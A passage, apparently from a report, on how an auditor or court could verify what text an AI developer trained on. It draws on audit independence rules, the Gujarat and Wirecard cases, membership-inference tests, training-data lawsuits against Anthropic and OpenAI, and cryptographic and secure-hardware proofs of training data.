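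A firm hired by the developer faces a self-review threat if it has already worked on the data. Suppose a consultancy designs the filter that removes private emails from a training set, and the developer then pays the same firm to test whether any remain. Every email the firm finds is evidence that its own filter failed. Under Rule 2-01, an auditor generally can't design a system that generates significant information for the accounts and then audit those accounts.

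Regulators don't depend on the developer for fees, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they may lack staff who can run the test, and the European AI Office has said it won't check whether a provider trained on particular content.

### Relying on a specialist

Few accountants could run a membership test themselves. Few could value an oil field either, and auditing standards allow them to use specialists. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains that the rules depend on whether the specialist works for the company, is employed by the audit firm, or is an outsider hired by the auditor.

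If a developer's own specialist has run the test, Appendix A of the PCAOB's AS 1105 applies. It requires the auditor to assess the specialist's skill and whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgment through employment, ownership, contracts or family ties. The auditor must also test the accuracy and completeness of any data the company supplied and evaluate the specialist's methods and main assumptions. The auditor must do more of this work when the specialist's conclusion matters more or the company has more influence over the specialist.

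When an auditor engages an outside specialist, the PCAOB's *AS 1210* requires a similar check of the specialist's skill and objectivity. The auditor and specialist must agree, and document, who will test the data and who will evaluate the assumptions. If a tie to the company affects the specialist's objectivity, the auditor must do extra work on the data, assumptions and methods, or find another specialist. The auditor treats a specialist with little objectivity the same way as one hired by the company.

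An auditor can do some of this without being able to compute a likelihood ratio. Suppose the specialist reports a p-value of 0.001 for Ana's mailbox. The important assumption is exchangeability, and the important data are the comparison emails. The auditor can ask where those emails came from and check whether they date from the same years as Ana's.

It isn't entirely clear which standard would apply. AS 1210 excludes specialists in information technology, whom the auditor has to supervise as members of the audit team. A membership test is partly statistics and partly computing, so one could argue for either treatment. Either way, the auditor remains responsible for the opinion and can't just attach the specialist's report.

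### When the client pays

Critics of the audit industry object that none of these rules deals with the main conflict, which is that the company pays its own auditor. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Sarbanes-Oxley restricted payments for other services but left audit fees in place. A firm hired by a developer to test for private emails would have the same conflict, because it might lose the client if it reported a positive result.

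Defenders reply that the audit committee hires the auditor, so managers can't easily dismiss one for being difficult. They also argue that a scandal would hurt a large audit firm more than losing one client would. Andersen's collapse after Enron supports this second argument, though the prospect of ruin didn't prevent the audit failure.

Another reply is that the PCAOB inspects the auditors. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, looking for audits in which the firm gave an opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, reports in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that inspectors found such a deficiency in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms,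 BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

Kramer doubts that four firms improved so much at once and suspects that the inspector, the PCAOB, has become more lenient. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB's budget for 2026 was $362.1 million, down 9.4%, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2025). The SEC appoints the board and must approve its budget and standards, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback* notes, so the PCAOB is not independent of politics.

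There is little direct evidence of leniency. Kramer notes that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. He infers that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to drop findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. He also puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000, but that figure is valid only if the inspected audits are a random sample. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, called them "a non-statistical sample" in a speech covered by CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, so inspectors may have picked easier audits in 2025.

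Membership testers have no inspector like the PCAOB, which is still operating. On 19 November 2026 the PCAOB approved a strategic plan up to 2030 and a budget for 2027, according to its *All Updates and News Releases* (2026). Logothetis wants its inspections to concentrate on audit firms' systems of quality control, with reviews of individual audits as a check on those systems.

### The Gujarat experiment

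The best evidence that payment changes what auditors report comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires certain factories to have their pollution audited every year. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

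In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Engineers then visited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's readings, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while back-checks showed that 59% did, so the auditors caught at most about 12% of the violators. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully for the treatment plants, so the improvement didn't come only from assigning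 more honest people.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from central payment alone. Back-checks or the higher fee may have mattered as much. But it is strong evidence that professional standards are not enough when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

A similar scheme for AI would charge developers a levy, pay testers from the pooled money and assign them to developers by lottery. Back-checks would be harder to arrange, because a second membership test may repeat the errors of the first, whereas an engineer can check a chimney reading with a second probe. The organizers could instead give testers some texts and an open model whose training data is public, without telling them which texts were in that data, and then check their answers against it.

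Better incentives worked in Gujarat because the auditors could measure smoke accurately once they had a reason to. But with today's membership tests, even a perfectly independent tester would miss most of the emails a developer trained on.

### Wirecard's bank balances

Independence also depends on how the evidence reaches the auditor. To check that a company has the cash it reports, an auditor writes to the bank, a procedure called confirmation. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets the current American rules. The auditor chooses which balances to confirm, sends the request directly to the bank, and receives the reply directly from it. If the reply goes to anyone else, the auditor asks the bank to resend it directly to the auditor. For cash held by others, the auditor must use confirmation or get the information directly from the outside source in another way, such as viewing the account on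 the bank's secure website.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows the risk of letting a company or its associates supply the audit evidence. Wirecard reported €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its balance sheet, and its auditor, EY, approved its financial statements for years. *EY failed to check Wirecard bank statements for 3 years* (Financial Times, 2020) reports that between 2016 and 2018 EY didn't ask a Singapore bank directly about accounts that supposedly held large sums, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

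By 2020 the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. In June both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false, and the company filed for insolvency within days. EY said it had been the victim of an elaborate fraud involving people in several countries. One of the banks gave that defense some support by saying a rogue employee had falsified a certificate. But asking the Singapore bank directly would have been an easy check years earlier.

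The PCAOB notes that a blank confirmation form, on which the bank fills in the balance itself, may give more reliable evidence than a form that states the balance and asks the bank to agree. An auditor could likewise ask a data broker to list everything it sold to a developer, instead of asking it to confirm only the sales the auditor already knows about. The list might reveal others. The auditor would also have to consider whether the broker had a reason to mislead, such as fear of losing a large customer.

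Some audit requests ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Under the standard, the PCAOB doesn't accept these alone as sufficient evidence, because people may fail to reply for many reasons. A membership test that misses most of the emails used in training has much the same weakness when it finds nothing.

### Querying without warning

A tester can copy much of this procedure. The closest equivalents are these:

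| Confirmation of a bank balance | Membership test |
|---|---|
| The auditor selects the balances | The tester selects the texts and keeps them secret |
| The request goes directly to the bank | The tester uses an ordinary account, or their own copy of an open model |
| The reply comes directly to the auditor | The tester saves every answer with its date and model version |
| The auditor follows up if no reply comes | The tester records a refusal as missing, not as a clean result |

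This imitates a bank confirmation only in part, because a bank is a separate company with its own records, while the developer controls the model. Testers could reach some commercial models through a cloud company that hosts them. AS 2310 allows intermediaries in confirmations, but the auditor has to check whether the audited company could override the intermediary's controls through financial, ownership or business ties. Amazon, for example, hosts Anthropic's Claude models and is a major investor in Anthropic, so an auditor would have to examine that relationship before relying on answers obtained through Amazon.

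If the tester uses an ordinary account, the developer is less likely to treat the queries specially, because it doesn't know that an audit is under way. The tester can also mix the suspect emails with the comparison emails in random order, so a developer that noticed the test still could not tell which were which. A second tester could send some of the same queries from another account and check whether the answers differ by more than the model's normal randomness.

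A large test is hard to keep secret. Niu, Ge and Huang's method takes 240 requests for Ana's eight-word email. Testing 5,990 emails of that length would take more than 1.4 million requests, many of them repeating the same few words, and a developer's monitoring software might well detect them. Submitting private emails also gives them to the developer, which could train a later model on them unless the account's settings or terms prevent it.

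The tester may also be biased, and keeping the test secret from the developer does not address that. To limit this bias, the tester can pre-register the analysis. Before sending the first query, they write down the claim, the texts, the comparison texts, the score, the threshold, the sample size, and the exclusion rules. They can publish a cryptographic commitment to this plan, as Li and colleagues do for their hidden marks. A colleague who doesn't know which emails are suspect can then compute the scores.

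The number of available tests makes this important. Shi and colleagues compared 18 on OLMo 2. If each has a 5% false positive rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags an unused email is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%

The tests' errors are related, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Ana's expert could run all 18 and report only the one that worked. A firm hired by the developer could instead report a test that found nothing, which would be even easier because the tests miss so much.

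Medical research gives some idea of how much advance registration can matter. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 reported a significant benefit. Treatments and standards of care also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

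A tester could still get around a private commitment by making ten plans and revealing only the one that gave the desired result. A public registry that dates and counts every plan would expose the other nine.

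## What evidence has settled real disputes about training data?

The training data lawsuits that have gone furthest have so far relied on company files, admissions and text the models produced, not on membership tests. The developers mostly haven't denied using the disputed texts, and the main dispute has been whether the law allowed it.

### Anthropic's library of pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. The company's two main sources of books were 7 million unauthorized copies and millions of print books that it bought in bulk, scanned and threw away, according to Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025). The unauthorized copies came from the pirate collections Books3, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reports.

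On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, before a trial on damages.

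Ertan and colleagues note that the decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of how the model behaved. The authors who sued didn't rely on the model's output either. They conceded that training had not led to copies of their books reaching the public, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in *Key fair use ruling clarifies when books can be used*.

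A membership test would have been little help to them. Anthropic lost the part of the case about downloading and keeping books, and it could have done both without training on any of them. A reliable positive result would only have confirmed that Anthropic trained on the books, which the judge allowed, and a reliable negative result would not have cleared it of piracy. Similarly, if a developer bought a leaked archive containing Ana's mailbox but left her emails out of the training data, a membership test would correctly find nothing, but the developer would still have her emails.

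### A quiz about paywalled books

The most prominent accusation that does rest on a membership test comes from the AI Disclosures Project, a research group at the Social Science Research Council. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested three OpenAI models on 34 technical books from the publisher O'Reilly Media. Each book has some text in a free preview and much more behind a paywall.

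They used *DE-COP*, a multiple-choice quiz that Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) designed for models that return only text. For Ana's email, the quiz would list "Grandad hid the spare key inside the tuba" along with three paraphrases, such as "Grandpa concealed the extra key in the tuba", and the model would have to pick the original. A model that had trained on the email should choose correctly more often.

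The procedure for the books was:

1. Take a passage of about 120 words and have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase it three times.
2. Ask the tested model which of the four versions appears word for word in the book. Repeat this with the versions in all 24 possible orders, in case the model prefers a certain position.
3. Average the share of correct answers over all the passages in a book. Guessing would give 25%.
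4. Compare books from before the model's training cutoff, which it may have seen, with books from after the cutoff, which it supposedly has not.

The last two columns below give the AUC for whole books. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Correct answers on books after the cutoff | AUC, free previews | AUC, paywalled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) |
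| GPT-4o Mini | 57% | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) |

Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI likely trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books, but they call the finding preliminary. The headline of the AI Disclosures Project's own announcement, *New Research Reveals OpenAI's Models Trained on Non-Public Copyrighted Content* (2025), left out that caution.

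The figure of 0.82 comes from very few books. After exclusions, the GPT-4o comparison had 19 books from 2020 to 2022 and five from 2024. That makes 95 possible pairs of an older and a newer book, and the older one scored higher in about 78 of them. One unusual book among the five would affect a fifth of the pairs. Rosenblat and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.64 for single passages, with a much narrower interval of 0.63 to 0.66. But that interval assumes the passages are independent, and they are not, because thousands of them come from the same 24 books.

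Dates are another problem, as they were for WikiMIA. All the suspect books are older than all the comparison books, so older technical writing in general might be more familiar to GPT-4o. To check this, Rosenblat and colleagues ran the quiz on GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff. It scored close to 0.5, so they argue that dates are unlikely to explain the result. This is some evidence, but they also say the smaller model may score low because it memorizes less. It may also be worse at distinguishing older from newer writing, in which case its low score wouldn't rule out an effect of dates on GPT-4o.

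Parts of the comparison books may also have been in the training data. O'Reilly Media sells early drafts of many books before publication, so parts of a book published in 2024 could have been available before the October 2023 cutoff. That would favor OpenAI, because it would make the two groups look more alike.

Nik Khah's later experiments with classic novels showed that a model can prefer an author's own wording without having memorized it. GPT-4o's 78% on the newer books is consistent with this. If the model chose Ana's sentence over three paraphrases, that would be very weak evidence that it had trained on her email without a comparison with similar emails it had never seen.

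Even if GPT-4o did train on the paywalled text, the quiz can't show how OpenAI got it. Rosenblat and colleagues found all the tested books in LibGen, but they acknowledge that users may have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT. The study also has a conflict of interest, because co-author Tim O'Reilly founded the company that publishes the books and the O'Reilly Foundation helped fund the work. An auditor with those ties would fail the SEC's independence rules. However, the researchers published their code, so others can check the analysis.

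### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters. Its evidence was that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

On 11 November 2025 the court largely ruled for GEMA. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages. It dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

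In GEMA's case against OpenAI, nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the lyrics that ChatGPT produced were not needed to prove it (Klos, 2025, *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*). The parties disputed whether the models had memorized the lyrics. The court decided that they had, and that a memorized text inside a model counts as a copy under copyright law. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court applied this exception only to preparing the training data, not to the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

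The ruling isn't final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

If OpenAI had denied training on the lyrics, the long passages of them in ChatGPT's answers would have been strong evidence against the denial. The passages would not have shown which copy OpenAI used, because song lyrics appear on many websites. The models could reproduce the lyrics from a simple request probably partly because the lyrics, unlike most private emails, are repeated in many places.

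### Searching OpenAI's data under court order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. A federal court in New York is hearing the case together with similar suits by other news publishers.

Unlike an outside tester, someone who sues in the United States can demand relevant records from the other side through a process called discovery. In February 2024, the Times asked OpenAI for documents about its use of Times articles. In September, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. It proposed a room in San Francisco, later called the sandbox, where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. The court ordered OpenAI to set it up. Microsoft later agreed to a similar arrangement. Its *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) provides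 for a secure room and a secured laptop with no access to unauthorized devices.

In a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July 2026, the publishers describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the OpenAI inspection (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say OpenAI engineers then erased their programs and search results from one of the machines, and that they spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

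The publishers' most serious allegation is that OpenAI had been able to search its training data all along. According to the motion, OpenAI had built tools to look for the publishers' articles as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and this emerged only when an OpenAI witness testified a second time in April 2026. These are one side's claims, and the public version of the motion omits much of the supporting testimony. But the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, had already found that objections during the witness's first appearance "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

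If the allegation is true, it should matter to an auditor, because the court arranged the inspection around OpenAI's statement about its own search tools, which the publishers could not check at the time. Even with access to the data, outsiders still depended on what the company told them about it.

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users. They asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. They allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 after a processing error. An auditor would worry about replacements on this scale because the deleted conversations may have differed from their replacements. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang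 ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word reproduction in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI also says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which summarizes the company's brief of 23 October. The publishers have asked the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample.

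In the same brief, OpenAI defends training on news articles as a "transformative" use, one that gives the material a new purpose. It also says it filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist, so how much of their material it used is partly in dispute. But if a model trained on news articles repeats them this rarely in everyday conversations, someone who finds no copied text in a few thousand answers learns almost nothing about its training data.

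Copied text in an answer can wrongly suggest that the model was trained on that text. OpenAI argues that the publishers confuse training with ChatGPT's web-browsing feature, which can fetch an article from a live site. The wording of the prompt matters too. The Times attached examples of copied articles to its complaint, and OpenAI later asked the court for the prompts and for permission to question the consultant who worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

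Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The publishers argue that training on their articles was not fair use and that they never gave an implied license (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). They claim rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a decision on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

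### Private messages and children's chats

In January 2025 a LinkedIn Premium customer sued the company in California, alleging that it had shared customers' private messages to train AI. LinkedIn denied this. The customer dropped the suit within two weeks, and the plaintiff's law firm said LinkedIn had shown that it didn't use the messages for that purpose.

LinkedIn's claim was almost the same as the one that matters most to Ana, "We did not use private messages", and the company's own evidence persuaded its opponents. Their concession deserves more weight than LinkedIn's denial because they had a financial interest in proving that it had used the messages. But no judge examined the evidence. An auditor would want to know what LinkedIn showed the lawyers, which models the evidence covered, and whether anyone had checked that it was complete.

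A newer proposed class action, still at the allegation stage, accuses OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent and training on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. OpenAI's disclosure under California law already lists information from users among its training data, so the case may depend less on whether chats were used in training than on whose chats they were and whether those users had validly agreed.

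Lawsuits can also expose personal texts. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to giving the news publishers the 20 million conversations, even with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to hand them over in January 2026. According to News Plaintiffs, he considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people the government had wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

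### Would a court accept a membership test?

An expert presenting a membership test in a US federal court would have to persuade the judge that the method is reliable. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court set out the main factors a judge can consider: whether the method has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether there are standards for applying it, and whether specialists generally accept it. A method can be admissible without satisfying all of them.

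Membership tests do well on the first two, since researchers have tested them extensively and published the results. The error rate is the biggest problem. An expert could truthfully report a false positive rate of 1% on OLMo 2, but the other side's lawyer would ask for the rate on the defendant's model and on emails like Ana's. Researchers also have no agreed standards for choosing among the many scores and thresholds, and Zhang and colleagues' objections show that specialists disagree about what a positive result proves. Ertan and colleagues add that if a developer can defeat a test by rewording its training data, the test isn't reliable enough for court.

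A test based on a randomly drawn string would have a much better chance, because its limit on false accusations holds for any model. The expert would still have to show that the draw was random and happened before the developer collected the data.

The *Bartz* and *GEMA* decisions give no guidance on whether a membership test is admissible, because those courts did not have to decide whether the texts were used in training. The question of admissibility may not come up often in cases that reach discovery. An expert could estimate a test's error rate more accurately by running it on texts that the developer is known to have used, but a court that can order the developer to identify such texts can also order it to search for the disputed ones.

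Membership tests could matter more if the training data no longer exists but the model does, because a test on the model might then be some of the best remaining evidence, despite its error rates. According to the news publishers' motion, authors suing OpenAI in the same proceedings plan to accuse it of destroying data related to books.

### A plaintiff's case and an auditor's opinion

In most US civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, which lawyers often describe as a probability above 50%. A probability of 95% can illustrate an auditor's reasonable assurance.

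At the rates that Banaei and colleagues measured with their ideal reference model (3.8% and 1%), a positive result multiplies the odds of use by 3.8. Suppose Ana has other evidence that a developer used her email, such as a broker's invoice. The probability based on that evidence alone would have to be at least:

| Probability required | Probability needed before a positive result |
|---|---|
| Just over 50% (civil plaintiff) | 21% |
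| 95% (illustrative auditor) | 83% |

Judges and juries don't calculate like this, and they may distrust a case built mainly on statistics. But the figures show how a weak test could help a plaintiff who already has a fairly good case.

The same test barely helps an auditor confirm that the developer did not use the email. If the auditor initially puts the probability that the email was not used at 50%, a negative result raises it to only 50.7%.

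Courts also answer narrower questions than auditors do. The judge in *Bartz* had to decide what Anthropic could lawfully do with the authors' books, not whether Anthropic had named all its sources. If the two sides agree on a fact, a court can usually accept it without further proof, as the Munich court did with the fact that the lyrics were used for training. An auditor has to gather evidence for the important claims in a statement even if nobody disputes them. An opinion on a training-data summary would also have to cover sources that no one has sued over.

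Missing evidence normally hurts the plaintiff, who has to prove the case, but US courts can change that if a party destroys electronic records it should have kept. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information may presume that the information was unfavorable to that party. An auditor could refuse to give a clean opinion without proving intent if a developer had deleted its training records and the auditor could not fill the gap with other evidence.

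## What could an auditor establish with access to records or data?

Outside auditors of AI systems usually work through the public interface, and developers rarely let them examine training data, according to the newsletter article *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. With more access, an auditor could search the data, compare it with contracts and logs, or repeat parts of the training. Each of these methods can give better evidence than a membership test on a finished model, provided the developer hands over what it actually used.

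### Looking up one email

The least a developer could offer is a lookup service, where Ana pastes in her email and gets a yes or a no. Shen and colleagues point out that even an honest developer has to decide what counts as a match. An exact search would miss her email if a filter had replaced "Grandad" with a placeholder, and a loose search for "Thanks, see you tomorrow" would match many strangers' emails. They also cite work by Ken Liu and colleagues in which language models reproduced passages that shared no word sequences of a set length with the training data. The models had assembled the passages from smaller fragments, so a truthful "no match" doesn't mean that the model can't produce the text.

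The service would create its own privacy problem. A burglar who knows the family could search for "the spare key inside the piano", then "inside the teapot", and so on until the answer is yes. To prevent this, the developer would have to accept searches only for long passages, which rules out Ana's email, or only from people who can show that the text is theirs.

The developer also built the index that produces the answers. An auditor could test it with texts from a public dataset named in the developer's summary. This would expose a broken index but not a selective one, because a dishonest developer would leave out only the mailboxes it denies using. A "yes" is therefore close to an admission, but a "no" is little better evidence than the developer's word until someone confirms that the index matches the data used in the training run.

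### Contracts, logs and controls

An auditor who can see the company's records can check how the data got there:

| Record | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices from data sellers | The files in the training store, and the summary |
| Crawler logs | The websites that the summary lists |
| Requests to delete personal data | The data as it stood when training began |
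| Code and logs of the filters | A sample of texts before and after filtering |
| Number of tokens in the declared files | Number of tokens that the training software counted |

These records can also provide evidence about consent, which a membership test can't. For example, a contract with a mail provider at least shows what the provider said about its users' consent.

The token counts work like the control totals that accountants use to check that no invoice has gone missing between two systems. If the declared files contain 18.00 trillion tokens and the training software counted 18.02 trillion, the developer has 20 billion tokens to explain, enough for about 15,000 mailboxes of a million words each. (Matching totals are weaker evidence, since a developer could have swapped one file for another of the same length.)

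Searching the data directly is also a nearly perfect test for an exact copy of an email. The auditor therefore needs 299 randomly drawn emails to rule out a usage rate of 1%, compared with about 680,000 for a weak membership test. However, the result covers only the data that the developer shows, and there is still no list of all private messages to sample from.

Auditors would therefore also test the controls that are meant to keep private messages out. They could open 29 accounts on the developer's mail service, fill them with invented correspondence, and search the training files for it months later. If the system let through 10% of mailboxes, the auditors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 29. A company's own staff could run such checks more often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists access controls and logging among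 the things an internal audit team might cover.

A developer can fabricate training records to deny that it used a text, as Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) showed for small image models in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*. An auditor would therefore test the controls over the records, as the rules on company-produced information already require. The auditor would check who can edit the logs, whether the software wrote them during training or someone assembled them afterwards, and whether they agree with the electricity bills and the cloud company's invoices, which the developer doesn't control.

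### Fixing the data before training

An auditor can detect later changes to a dataset if the developer deposits the dataset's cryptographic hash with the auditor before training. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The deposit is a commitment, like the ones that fix hidden marks and test plans in advance.

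To commit to many documents at once, the developer hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. It can then prove that a given document belongs to a set of a billion by supplying about 30 hashes, because a billion is roughly 2³⁰. If the developer sorts the document hashes first and the auditor checks the order, it can also prove that Ana's email is absent by showing the two adjacent hashes that the email's hash would fall between. This works only for the exact text, since one extra comma gives the email an unrelated hash.

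*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) extends the idea to a ledger of the training itself. Each entry contains the step number, the documents in that batch, some test results and a fingerprint of the updated weights. A chain of hashes links the entries:

fingerprint of entry t = hash(fingerprint of entry t − 1, contents of entry t)

Altering an early entry changes every later fingerprint. The auditor recomputes the dataset's fingerprint and the chain, checks that the first and last weights are the right ones, and looks for inconsistencies in the test results.

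The ledger doesn't prove that the listed documents produced the weights. A developer could commit to a clean dataset, train on a different one, and write document numbers from the clean dataset into every entry. A commitment shows that nobody has changed a record since a certain date, but the record may already have been false by then.

### Checking saved models against the declared data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, try to close that gap with a protocol they call proof-of-training-data:

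1. The developer hashes its dataset and uses the result to set the model's random starting weights and to shuffle the data. Changing a single document would change both, so the developer can't easily invent a dataset to fit a model it has already trained.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Afterwards it gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
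3. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the verifier takes about 1% of the texts that the developer says it used there and measures how much the model improved on them.
4. The verifier repeats the training for any stretch that looks suspicious and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The third step is itself a membership test, with two advantages that an outsider lacks. The reference model is the same model from just before it saw the text, and the verifier measures the effect before later training can erase it. The score is

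jump = fall in the text's loss − average fall in the loss of held-out texts

If the loss on Ana's email fell from 4.24 to 4.01 while the average loss on held-out texts fell from 3.02 to 3.00, the jump would be 0.21.

The verifier can use these scores to estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Call a jump low if it would be among the lowest 10% for held-out texts. Then

share skipped ≤ share of declared texts with a low jump / 10%

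If 3% of the declared texts have a low jump, the developer skipped at most about 30% of the declared texts. In trials on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, this estimate distinguished honest training from runs that skipped as little as 5% of a stretch. These checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the training, not counting any repeated stretches. An auditor could use them to test a developer's claim that it used a listed dataset.

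Undeclared data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't score texts it doesn't have. Choi and colleagues instead looked at how far the weights moved. The distance was noticeably greater when a stretch included 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more from GitHub, and repeating the training confirmed the mismatch. A stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% was about 25 million tokens, or roughly 18 mailboxes of a million words each. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens with 1,000 checkpoints, 5% of a stretch would be nearly 700 such mailboxes.

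Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection, and that the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the developer can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet. Storage could also be a burden. *SciCheck* (2026), a similar system for scientists, reduces it by committing to all the checkpoints from each pass through the data and keeping only those later drawn for checking.

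### Replaying, sealing and proving the training

Later methods try to account for every training step. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use a program that runs alongside the training software and signs a record of each update, with fingerprints of the data and the weights. The program repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. A verifier can use the record to check whether a given text was in the data. When Liu and Sharma added undeclared text evenly throughout a run, in amounts large enough to corrupt a model's behavior, the system detected it almost every time. They found Choi and colleagues' tests unreliable for detecting such additions.

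Evenly spread additions are the easy case. If only a replay can expose a false update, then

chance of catching at least one false update = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

where k is the number of false updates. For 300 it is 95%. But a million-word mailbox would fit into three of the batches that Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2, and the chance of catching one of those three is only 3%. The auditor could ask for more replays, at a higher cost. The auditor also has to trust that the developer, who runs the signing program on its own machines, can't forge its output.

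Secure hardware addresses the forgery. Some recent processors can isolate a program so that even the machine's operator can't alter it through software, and can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this to link a model to its dataset. The protected program fingerprints each text as it reads it, so the developer can't show one file to the auditor and feed another to the model. The paper's threat model excludes physical tampering with the chips, but a developer that owns the building has physical access to them. *PAL*M* also leaves training across many machines to future work, although leading models need thousands of chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers full training inside the protected area often impractical on older equipment, and instead has the protected part recheck random samples of work done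 outside it.

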